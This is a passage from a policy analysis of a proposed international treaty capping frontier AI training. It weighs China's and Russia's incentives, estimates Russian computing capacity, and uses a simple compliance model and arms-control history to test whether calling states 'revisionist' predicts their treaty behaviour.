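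The MIRI draft's restrictions on chip research would be a harder obstacle. They apply equally to everyone but would keep China's chip industry years behind its competitors. China might accept restrictions that let its engineers copy existing chips but not develop better ones. This would let China catch up to the current level, although the United States would worry about where the additional chips went.

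Access to foreign chips would help persuade China to join, but perhaps less than Americans expect. Beijing's delay over the H200 suggests that it strongly wants to avoid depending on a supplier who can cut it off. A promise of chips would be more persuasive if the treaty protected deliveries from sudden changes in American law and let China keep its own chip factories, subject to inspection. The chips would also have to go to monitored data centres, because otherwise they would make it easier for China to cheat.

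Shared benefits could include medical discoveries, safety research, and access to existing models for developing countries. Such access would suit China, which wants to speak for those countries. Help with cyber defence would address a more immediate fear, because a limit on new training would leave models such as Mythos in American hands and Chinese networks exposed to them. Triolo proposes in DigiChina that Washington consider letting China benefit from such models for defence. Intelligence agencies would resist, because each country spies on the other through the kinds of software flaws that the models would help repair.

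China would probably be most willing to sign an agreement that set the same low ceiling for all parties, let it develop its chips up to the current standard, and gave it a real share in running the inspections. It would still have to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres. If the United States offered those terms and China refused, the sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now.

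## Russia's interests and stated position on limits to AI

Unlike China, Russia almost certainly can't currently build the systems that an AI agreement would forbid. It could still damage the agreement, because it has nuclear weapons, a veto in the UN Security Council, skilled hackers and plenty of electricity. Negotiators therefore have to decide how much Russia's signature matters and what to do if they never get it.

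### How capable Russia is

Putin told reporters in Shenzhen in November 2026 that Russia has "global advantages" in AI, according to TASS's *Russia has global advantages in AI development sphere*. But an outside index from 2023 ranked Russia 19th for infrastructure, around 29th for staff and 39th for research, behind New Zealand and Greece (cited in Pomozova and Litvak 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*). The economist Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's low standing on the war, sanctions, emigration and weak property rights.

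The two main Russian model families are GigaChat, from the state-owned bank Sber, and Alice AI, from the internet company Yandex. Kiselev calls GigaChat a niche product that sells mainly to the Russian state. Sber's head, German Gref, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that the main obstacle was a lack of computing power (Life.ru, *«Нам есть что предъявить»*). If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind the Americans, Gref's estimate would put Russia about a year behind the frontier.

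That is probably too generous, since Gref was judging his own product. Russian developers also borrow heavily from Chinese ones. GigaChat 3 Ultra, which Sber published in November 2025, has the same basic architecture as DeepSeek-V3, and Yandex built one of its main 2025 models on top of Alibaba's Qwen. A country can stay six months behind for years this way, but would fall back quickly if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models.

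Russia can't make chips for frontier training. Its best factories are roughly at the level leading manufacturers reached in 2004, and the United States and its allies banned sales of advanced chips to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The pro-government agency Regnum claims in *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России* that Russians train models on domestic computing power, which can be true only in the sense that the computers are in Russia.

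Yandex's three largest supercomputers, all built before the invasion, contain 3,776 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Smugglers have since brought in newer chips. Trade data that Bloomberg reported in October 2024 show an Indian pharmaceutical company sending Russia 1,111 high-end Dell servers in five months. With eight chips in each, that would be 8,888 chips of roughly H100 class. The table estimates what these chips could do at half their peak speed, with a hypothetical large cluster for comparison:

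| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex's 3,776 A100s | 20 days | 5 years | 54 years |
| The 8,888 smuggled chips, if all in one place | 1.3 days | 4 months | 3.6 years |
| 100,000 H100s | under 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

The buyers of the smuggled servers aren't publicly known, and the servers may be scattered among dozens of companies and ministries. But the shipment came from a single supplier and may have more than ten times the capacity of Yandex's three machines, which is a reason not to treat Russia's computing power as negligible.

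Russia has also lost many of the people it would need. Its digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the country's total, had left that year. Few of them worked on AI, and some have returned. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius, a Dutch company that signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev thinks no company based in Russia could have won that contract.

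Pomozova and Litvak, who both work at Moscow universities, believe that Russia probably still has enough staff and computers for critical defence research. This is plausible, because the military AI Russia uses most needs few staff and little computing power. In 2025 Ukrainian intelligence took apart a Russian drone that finds its own targets. It contained an Nvidia module about the size of a bank card, and no proposed training limit would affect such a drone.

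### What Russian leaders say about limits

No senior Russian official appears to have publicly proposed or accepted a limit on the size of training runs. The closest thing to an official position is Putin's 2023 response to calls for a moratorium on generative AI. He said it was impossible to prohibit technological development, and that Russia should become one of the best places in the world to develop AI.

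He repeated the point on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference in Moscow. According to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, he said Russia must not introduce "excessive bans" or try to block technologies, because "this is simply impossible to do". He was talking mainly about rules inside Russia, so this is weaker evidence about a treaty than his 2023 answer.

In the same speech, Putin expressed some doubt about the value of the race. In 2017 he said that whoever led in AI would be "ruler of the world", and Western writers have quoted him ever since as proof that Russia will race. He now says that the situation has changed "radically" and that owning the latest AI doesn't guarantee technological superiority. He also said that the most advanced models need ever larger computing centres and that their commercial success is "most likely not guaranteed", as Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure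 That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports. He seems to expect less from a breakout than he did in 2017. But the leader of a country that is behind has an obvious reason to say that being ahead matters less, and he also promised to keep developing Russian models.

Putin's main theme was sovereignty. He said foreigners must never again be able to press a "button" and make everything in Russia stop working, which is roughly what happened when Western software companies left in 2022. He also worries that models trained abroad will teach Russians foreign values. He therefore thinks Russia should set the safety requirements for its own models. A year earlier, according to Sputnik's *Путин* (2025), he had gone further, saying that Russian specialists must fully control every stage of developing domestic systems, including checks of the finished product.

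The MIRI draft would require an American and a Chinese inspector to approve a medium-sized Russian training run on the spot, which is very hard to reconcile with that demand. Russia could more easily accept inspectors who only counted chips and read power meters, since Russians would still control the models.

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy head of Russia's Security Council, has come closest to endorsing international limits. In September 2026, after Amodei's essay, he wrote that the obvious course was for states to agree on common principles for regulating AI, which would give humanity "at least some chance" of controlling it. Moskva 24's *Медведев* (2026) reports that he thought fears of losing control were not groundless. But Kommersant's *Медведев усомнился в возможности на международном уровне регулировать ИИ* reports that he expected corporate greed to prevent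 any agreement, leaving people to hope for mercy from the winner. Medvedev is known for provocative posts, and this one contained no proposal that negotiators could take up.

In February, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov compared fear of AI to the English revolts against the first mechanical looms and said he was sure AI would prove as useful as the looms had, according to Gazeta.ru's *Песков провел параллель между опасениями с ИИ и появлением ткацких станков*.

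Russian officials have said far more about AI as a weapon. Putin has ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Peskov said in October that some countries were militarising AI and that Russia had to be ready, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Песков констатировал стремление ряда стран к использованию ИИ в качестве оружия* (2026). In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have opposed a new binding treaty and argued that existing laws of war are enough. In 2023, the United States proposed that the five main nuclear powers agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, but according to Kommersant, substantive talks never began, partly because of the confrontation over Ukraine.

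These positions concern military uses of AI, so they are poor evidence about whether Russia would accept limits on training. Russia could refuse any restriction on its drones and still accept a cap on very large models, since it can barely build them. Putin's one encouraging remark from Shenzhen was also about uses of AI. He said the leaders of Russia, China and the United States had agreed to pay attention to certain uses that could threaten security, according to Prime's *Лидеры России, Китая и США договорились о безопасности использования ИИ* (2026).

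### Signing because it costs little

A limit on training could suit Russia well. Russia is so unlikely to overtake the United States or China that it has little reason to refuse a pause in the hope of doing so, as another trailing state might. If every country capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, Russia would give up almost nothing it could otherwise do in the next few years, and its rivals would stop getting further ahead.

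The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would restrict Russia more. Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra uses about 36 billion of its parameters for each token, or fragment of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model like this would reach the ceiling after about 4.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which is almost the same size, used 14.8 trillion. Sber would probably have to stop making models as large as the ones it already has, and Putin would have to explain why Russia's sovereign models had stopped growing.

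To sign and comply with an agreement, Russia would have to locate its chips, including the smuggled ones, and let foreigners see them. Controlling its companies would be easy, since only a few firms train large models and the state owns half of Sber. The military's chips would be harder to account for. Russia destroyed the chemical weapons it declared, but that didn't rule out a hidden supply. Similarly, a complete register of Sber's data centres would prove little about the defence ministry's.

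Western governments could object to Russia's membership because the draft lets members buy AI chips, and few of these governments want to sell them to a country that is fighting Ukraine. They could admit Russia while keeping their own export bans, but Russia would then gain less by signing. Chinese influence would probably be the best way to persuade Russia to join, since China would be asking its partner for a fairly small concession. Russia is also one of 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, which Western countries have not joined, so it already accepts China as the host of an AI institution.

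Russia's signature would be useful even if Russia gave up little by signing, because inspectors would gain access to some Russian data centres and customs officers could ask for records of where the chips came from.

### Asking for a price

If other countries want Russia to sign an agreement, Moscow may demand concessions in return. Putin took that approach when he set conditions for returning to New START. For an AI agreement, he might ask for sanctions relief, chips, or equal status with Washington and Beijing.

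Sanctions relief would be the hardest to deliver. The European Union, Britain and Japan impose their own sanctions, and a 2017 law lets the US Congress review any major easing of the American ones, so an American president and Xi could not promise relief by themselves. Chips would be a strange reward for not building AI, because they would give Russia the means to break the agreement later. Access to computing power in monitored data centres abroad would be safer, but it would leave foreigners in control of the "button" Putin fears.

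Status would be easier to give Russia. AFP's analysts said that Putin won recognition as a major power just by attending the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Xi Hosts First China-U.S.-Russia Leaders' Summit in Shenzhen* (2026). The declaration he signed there has no monitoring mechanism. Russia might accept a permanent council seat without a veto, and some Russian inspectors. A veto would be bad for the other members, because Russia could block inspections to win concessions elsewhere.

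China would have a decisive say over Russia's status because the draft's council decides by consensus. China might like having a friendly government on the council, but it would no longer be the United States' only equal there, and the United States would probably demand a seat for Britain or Japan in return.

Russia could also be offered access to existing models in return for complying. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's envoy for technology (not the Kremlin spokesman of the same name), said in July 2026 that the world was dividing according to who had access to AI models, as the American and Chinese governments restricted the most advanced ones (Vesti.ru, *Песков рассказал о роли человека в новой реальности ИИ*). Giving Russian hospitals and laboratories supervised access would address that complaint without handing over any chips.

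Russia's bargaining position depends on how much damage it could do by refusing an agreement. If it could do very little, the other parties should offer it little more than a seat in the negotiations.

### Hosting, stealing and obstructing

Russia's energy would help it host AI research that an agreement forbids. Putin said in Shenzhen that Russia's nuclear technology, hydrocarbons and hydropower made it a "good partner" for countries that want AI, according to Prime's *Путин заявил, что у России есть энергия для развития ИИ* (2026), though he wasn't offering to host forbidden research. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts, roughly a seventh of the output of one large reactor.

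The main limit would be chips. At the pace of the Indian shipments, Russia would need almost five years to collect 100,000 chips, and the first ones would be wearing out by then. Russia could also struggle to find customers. Kiselev points out that no global corporation wants to give Russian agencies access to its data, and a company with a valuable secret model would have even more reason to avoid Russia. A foreign government that trusted Moscow might take the risk.

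Research on algorithms is a more serious danger because it needs little equipment. Russia still trains excellent mathematicians, and it could hire foreign ones whose research had become illegal at home. Some would probably come for the money or the freedom to continue their research, but it seems unlikely that many would leave London or Beijing for a country that is at war and has had trouble keeping its own specialists. Members could make the move less attractive by offering these researchers well-paid work that the agreement allows.

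China has more power over the chip supply than anyone except the United States and Taiwan. In 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said about 90 percent of Russia's imported microelectronics came from China. That year many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments after the United States threatened to punish banks that financed Russia's war industry. China could probably cut the flow of AI chips to Russia sharply, though it couldn't stop every smuggler. So far it has been unwilling to weaken a partner it relies on against the United States.

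Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. That fits in the memory of 16 H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft would leave unregistered. Sixteen chips could serve only a few users, but Russia has thousands of chips.

Russian intelligence has the skills to try to steal advanced AI models. In 2020 it broke into several American government departments through software made by SolarWinds, and the same group later read the emails of senior Microsoft executives. China has little influence over this, and its own laboratories are potential targets. Only better security at AI companies would do much to prevent theft. A halt to training would at least limit the loss, because Russia would have no newer models to steal.

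Russia could do the most to obstruct an AI treaty if the treaty depended on the United Nations. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, from which it was buying artillery shells. China abstained. The sanctions remained in force, but the panel stopped reporting violations.

Russia could do the same to a UN body that inspected data centres, or encourage its partners to denounce the agreement as an American and Chinese cartel. It already wants to harmonise AI laws with partners in BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies, and in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. China belongs to both groups and could block a common position against an agreement it had signed. The United States and China could also avoid most of the problem by setting up their own inspectorate outside the UN, as the MIRI draft proposes.

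### Whether Russia has to join at the start

An agreement doesn't need Russia at the start, provided that Russia can't build frontier AI outside it. It does need China, because Chinese companies would soon take the lead if China stayed out.

To get ahead of members, Russia would have to do more than exceed the treaty's ceiling. They would still have their existing models, and the largest training runs of 2025 already used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Russia refused to join and attempted a 10²⁷ FLOP run on 10,000 H100-class chips in one place, the run would take more than three years, and other governments would have a fair chance of finding a cluster of that size.

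Better algorithms would shorten that time. If they kept cutting the necessary computing by a factor of three each year, then after about two years the same cluster could get an equivalent result in a little over four months. Progress would probably slow if the leading laboratories stopped contributing, but Russia could speed it up again with stolen methods or foreign researchers. The MIRI drafters similarly estimate that if the United States and China stopped, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

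Two years is enough time for members to start the agreement without Russia, but not enough for them to ignore Russia. They would have to keep new chips from reaching it from the first day, and China would have to police its own exporters. If Chinese companies kept selling AI chips to Russia, the United States would suspect that China was building a reserve outside the agreement in case it collapsed. Chinese customs records on trade with Russia would therefore be one of the earliest ways to check whether China was complying.

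The members could meanwhile keep a council seat open for Russia on fixed terms, with no veto and no sanctions relief. Russia might well refuse at first, since it could hope for a better offer as its chips became more useful. The members would then have to ensure that Russia lost out by waiting, mainly by keeping chips scarce. If they couldn't, they would need Russia in the agreement after all, and Russia could demand more for joining.

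## When the distinction fails to predict behaviour

Russia might sign a limit on training because it would give up little by doing so, and China might refuse one because the limit would freeze an American lead. We can make both forecasts from what each country stands to gain or lose, without calling either one "revisionist". The label is useful to negotiators only if it adds information beyond those interests, and the earlier compliance condition gives a rough idea of how much it can add.

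### Two states under one treaty

Take two states that see no danger in the forbidden system (*q* = 0), expect nothing from the race that follows detection (*N* = 0) and face a small penalty for cheating (*S* = 5). Each complies if the chance of timely detection, *p*, is at least

(*T* − *R*) / (*T* + 5)

The status-quo state values restraint (*R*) at 10 and a successful breakout (*T*) at 100, as in the earlier example. The revisionist state benefits less from the existing balance and would gain more by overturning it, so it values restraint at 4 and breakout at 120. The status-quo state complies once the probability of detection reaches 90/105, or about 0.86. The revisionist state complies only once it reaches 116/125, or about 0.93.

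If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a breakout in time, both kinds of state would comply, and at 80 percent both would cheat. They would behave differently only between 86 and 93 percent. Knowing which kind of state he was dealing with would therefore help a negotiator only if he knew the chance fell in that range, and nobody can estimate the quality of AI monitoring that closely.

Now suppose that breakout is worth ten times as much to both states, 1,000 and 1,200. The thresholds rise to about 0.985 and 0.993, and the gap between them shrinks to less than one percentage point. When breakout is worth this much, it hardly matters whether a state values restraint at 4 or at 10. Either state would cheat under any monitoring system that inspectors could realistically build.

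Suspicion can even reverse the order, giving a status-quo state a higher threshold than a revisionist although its aims haven't changed. Suppose that, with the original numbers, the status-quo state fears a 10 percent chance that its rival is cheating unseen, in which case it would lose 100. Restraint is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The state's threshold rises to 101/105, or about 0.96, which is above that of a revisionist with no such fear. Since an open race is worth 0, the state would also do better to withdraw than to stay and comply.

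| What changes | Status-quo state complies from | Revisionist state complies from |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Breakout is worth ten times as much to both | 0.985 | 0.993 |
| The status-quo state fears a 5 percent chance of hidden cheating | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| It fears a 10 percent chance | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The two lines cross when the status-quo state's fear reaches about 7 percent. Most governments probably suspect their main rival of more than that.

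These results depend on invented numbers, and someone who thinks the label predicts behaviour could fairly choose others. If a revisionist valued breakout at 1,000 while a status-quo state still valued it at 100, their thresholds would be 0.99 and 0.86, and the label would matter over a much wider range. Hitler's Germany may have been such a revisionist. The label's usefulness therefore depends on whether a revisionist would want frontier AI far more than a satisfied state would, and there are good reasons to think a satisfied state would also want it very badly.

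### Racing for safety

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how states that want only safety can end up in an arms race. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they take similar steps. The dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence, and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

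A state that wants only to be safe can build fixed fortress guns, which can't be used to invade anyone. A neighbour that buys tanks and bridging equipment instead reveals its aggressive aims. But when the same equipment serves both attack and defence, satisfied and aggressive states buy the same things, so outsiders learn little about either's intentions from its purchases. Jervis thought the most dangerous situation was one in which attack also had the advantage, because then even a peaceful state has a reason to attack first.

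General-purpose AI is close to the bad end of the second scale. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair hospital networks or break into somebody else's, and the training run and chips are the same in both cases. It is less clear whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A defender with the better model can find the flaws first, but installing the repairs across a country may take months, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired network. Even a short lead is therefore valuable to both attackers and defenders.

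American officials already give defensive reasons for staying ahead. On 20 November 2026, Scott Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier", according to Frudd (2026), a reporter for The Epoch Times. Chinese officials who worry about Anthropic's Mythos model have the same reason to want one of their own. Both sides may be sincere, but a model that protects one country threatens the other. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds that leaders often assume a great power that lags in AI will soon lose that status, which speeds up the competition further.

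A treaty could make the two kinds of state easier to tell apart. Suppose it allowed large data centres only if the connections between groups of chips were too slow for training. A government that wanted AI for its hospitals and tax offices would lose little by accepting, while one planning a breakout would have to rebuild the connections, which takes time and which inspectors could see. A government's reaction to the proposal would therefore be better evidence of its intentions than its record in the UN General Assembly. But the military would still want models for cyber defence, and inspecting the connections would not show whether a finished model is repairing networks or attacking them.

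### A freeze that favours the leader

Whether a state is ahead or behind when limits take effect can matter more than its view of the international order. The clearest example is the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and would inspect every country. No government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

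Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

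Stalin's government was revisionist by almost any definition. It had begun a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, and it might well have cheated if it had signed the Baruch Plan. But the plan would have looked bad to any rival of the United States. It asked other countries to open their territory and hand over their uranium while the Americans kept their bombs until some later stage. If the agreement broke down, American scientists would still have known how to make more. Gromyko's Soviet counterproposal was no fairer, because it would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

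Britain, a satisfied power and a close American ally, voted for the Baruch Plan, so the distinction did predict votes in the commission. But Britain risked little by voting for the plan, because Moscow was clearly going to block it. In August 1946 a new American law ended most of the nuclear cooperation Britain had enjoyed during the war, and in January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. They did not want to depend on Washington or lose their influence over it. Both Britain and the Soviet Union, which trailed the United States, ended up with a weapons programme, although only Britain was satisfied with the existing order.

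The two-state example can reproduce this. Suppose a freeze is worth 12 to a revisionist that is ahead and only 2 to a status-quo state that is behind, with breakout worth 120 and 100 as before. The revisionist now complies from 0.86 and the status-quo state from 0.93, which reverses their earlier order. China's objection to a frozen American lead likewise comes from being behind, so a Chinese government that supported every existing institution could still raise it.

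### No AI order to defend

People can argue about whether a state supports the existing rules in trade or nuclear policy, but no international rules limit AI training. The nearest thing to a status quo is unrestricted development with the United States ahead, and a treaty would overturn it.

If we apply the label to that situation, it predicts the reverse of what people usually use it to predict. The satisfied state should oppose a limit and the dissatisfied one should be more interested. On 24 September 2026, before meeting Xi, Trump said of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", a remark from a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Hardly anyone has ever stated a status-quo preference more plainly, and it was a reason to have no agreement. (He added that this was China's position as well, which would make China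 a status-quo state too.)

Preserving a lead in AI also requires constant change, unlike in most fields, where a state can defend what it has by standing still. A developer that stopped training new models would fall behind within a year. Trump told the UN General Assembly that month that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. The conservative site RedState's *Trump* (2026) reports that he also rejected any "globalist scheme" of control in the speech. He aimed to keep the existing distribution of power by building larger systems.

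China has been promoting a global AI organisation, including at the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea. According to Dunya News' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, Beijing also used the summit to present itself as a steady defender of open trade, a role the United States had long played. The proposed organisation could be called revisionist, but the Baruch Plan would also have created new rules with its proposer, the United States, at their centre. Few people think that plan showed that Washington couldn't keep a treaty.

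### Danger to both sides

A revisionist may also comply because it fears the technology. Suppose both states think the forbidden system has a 10 percent chance of causing its maker a loss of 500. An undetected breakout is then worth 0.9 × 120 − 0.1 × 500 = 58 to the revisionist, and its threshold drops from 0.93 to 0.86, the same as that of a status-quo state with no such fear. The revisionist would comply without monitoring if it put the danger at about 19 percent, and the status-quo state would do so at 15 percent. Leaders' views of the risk could easily differ by more than those four points, so a negotiator would learn more by asking what a government's scientists are telling it than by asking whether the state is revisionist.

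There is only thin evidence of shared concern. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) says that the US and China both want to avoid AI attacks on each other and the release of rogue systems, but that they are unlikely to trust each other to follow common norms. According to The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi Trump talks*, Michael Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong told AFP that both sides worry about where an AI arms race might lead and understand the need for guardrails. Worry about attacks only weakly supports a cap on training, because a government can also respond by building better defences. Only the worry about rogue systems gives a government a reason to stop its own project.

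McNamara suggests a way to start when trust is low, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT). One power takes a small step on its own and keeps inviting the others to match it. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against such tests. Each superpower regarded the other as bent on expansion, and the Soviet Union had ended an informal testing pause less than two years before.

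That agreement was relatively easy because other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere, and because testing could continue underground. An AI equivalent might begin with one government announcing its largest training runs in advance. If this cut the status-quo state's estimate of the chance of hidden cheating from 10 to 5 percent, its threshold would fall from 0.96 to 0.91. McNamara thinks the European Union is most likely to move first, because it lags in AI and cares less about military advantage. For the same reason, its example might have little influence, since restricting European developers would do little to reassure the United States or China about each other.

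### American conduct by the same test

The United States has a mixed record of joining agreements and staying in them, even though it built much of the present order and should be the easiest case for the label.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 kept American and Soviet missile defences very small, so that neither side could attack and then block the other's retaliation. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left six months later. He argued that the treaty stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia, which wanted to keep the treaty, responded by abandoning START II, an arms reduction agreement that had never taken effect. The United States broke no rule by leaving, and it did not accuse Russia of cheating. It left because it had come to value missile defence more than the restraint the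 treaty secured, and because Russia was too weak to punish it for leaving.

In 2018 the United States also left the nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. The deal was a political agreement, not a treaty, and its American critics had real complaints about what it left out. Still, Iran, the supposed revisionist, kept to the limits for a year after the United States, the supposed guardian of the international order, had left, and only then began to exceed them.

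Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023, which put it in the same legal position as the United States and China, although scholars place the three states in different categories.

The United States has recently been less willing than China to sign general statements on AI. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The declaration was not binding, so China's signature proves very little. The refusal is a little more informative, since a government that won't sign a vague text because it dislikes international regulation is unlikely to welcome a precise one.

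Votes at the United Nations allow a more direct comparison. The table includes votes in the First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does.

| Text | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (First Committee, 2023) | For | Against | Abstained |
| Military uses of AI (2025) | Against | Against | Did not vote against |
| AI in nuclear command (General Assembly, 2025) | Against | Against | Did not vote against |

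The 2023 votes fit the distinction fairly well. The United States, the status-quo state, supported the text, while Russia, the more aggressive revisionist, opposed it and China, the more cautious one, abstained. But in 2025 the United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against a resolution on military AI, after backing a similar one in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American diplomats objected that the text could lead towards a global governance system, though it mainly called for a three-day meeting. The United States had changed presidents between the two votes, but its place in the world was much the same.

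The text on nuclear command demanded that humans keep control over nuclear weapons. The committee passed it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the opponents. The full Assembly passed it by 118 to 9, according to the United Nations. At least three of the opponents have nevertheless accepted the principle of human control. President Biden did so in his 2024 agreement with Xi, which followed months of reported resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024), and Britain and France have made similar promises. Most of the opponents have nuclear weapons or are friendly with a state that does. That gives them a shared interest, which has little to do with whether they like the international order.

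Most countries keep supporting rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In 2025, a resolution on these weapons passed by 156 votes to 5 in a UN General Assembly committee (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025) and by 164 to 6 in the full Assembly (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). These votes can't bind the states that build the weapons.

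The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 worked by consensus, so a few states could block what the majority wanted. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty quickly. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and the 128 members agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028, leaving its legal force open, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections also forced several meetings to be cancelled. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

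China may look more cooperative in these comparisons than it is. Since 2018 it has said that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, though not their development. But it defines them as weapons that nobody can stop once they are running, which is so narrow that the ban might cover nothing any army wants. A state can also look cooperative in such talks while others block an agreement, and we don't know how China would vote if its vote were decisive.

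The most striking American evidence is a remark by Trump. Frudd reports that on 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen summit, Trump told a White House press conference that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, short for "super intelligence". He had said almost the same thing at the United Nations in September. If Putin's 2017 remark about ruling the world is evidence that Russia puts a very high value on breakout, Trump's is evidence that the United States does too.

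At the same press conference, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he explained, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would cover. CBS News' *Trump holds White House news conference after meeting Xi and Putin* (2026) notes that he has strongly opposed restrictions on AI at home. In eight weeks he went from rejecting any global scheme, to wanting AI left alone, to promising some kind of joint limit with his main rival.

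Politicians exaggerate, so it would be unwise to infer payoffs from any of these remarks. But the change in September and November is hard to explain by America's type, which can't have changed twice in one autumn. KJZZ reports that technology outages had become serious enough for Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and that voters of both parties had turned against unlimited data centre construction in the midterm elections. These ordinary domestic pressures seem a likelier explanation.

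### What the label can still explain

Some analysts think a state's character matters more than this allows. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls, which he calls the only way to change Beijing's calculations. The advice may be sound, but it is hard to reconcile with the prediction. If pressure can change what China does, then its behaviour depends on what it stands to gain or lose, as the compliance condition assumes, and its character determines less than he suggests.

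Defenders of the label can better reply that a treaty involves more than a single decision to cheat or comply. A status-quo state should let inspectors in more readily, correct a violation when somebody finds one, and do less harm with any lead it gains.

The evidence that revisionist states are more resistant to inspections is weaker than one might expect. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. Its 1998 law on chemical inspections lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. China and Russia are generally much more closed than the United States. But secrecy comes mainly from how a country is governed and what it has to hide, and negotiators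 can observe that secrecy directly. A negotiator who already knows that inspectors can't visit a Chinese military site learns little more from hearing that China is revisionist.

The distinction doesn't predict well how states respond to accusations either. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China treated the South China Sea award in much the same way thirty years later.

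The Soviet Union sometimes admitted violations. In 1983, American satellites spotted a radar the size of a stadium near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for years, then agreed in 1989 to tear the radar down, and that October its foreign minister admitted that the radar had broken the treaty. The same government kept denying its biological weapons programme, whose laboratories outsiders could not enter, after admitting the violation that was visible in satellite photographs.

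The United States and Russia handled chemical weapons differently, and the difference favours the distinction's defenders. The United States missed the treaty's final deadline of 2012 by eleven years, partly because people living near the depots objected to burning the weapons. Russia missed it by five. But the American delay was public from the beginning and inspectors could follow it, whereas Russia's declaration was later found to have omitted the nerve agent used in Salisbury. Such openness lowers suspicion, and suspicion had pushed the status-quo state's threshold above the revisionist's.

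The label is most useful for judging what a state would do with a lead. Which government gets a decisive advantage matters a great deal to Ukraine or Taiwan, even if every government would be equally tempted to seek one. During the American nuclear monopoly, Britain and France did not expect Washington to conquer them, but they had reason to fear what Stalin would have done with the same monopoly. A country might therefore tolerate a small risk of cheating by a state it considers satisfied, but insist on near-certainty that a state it considers aggressive is complying.

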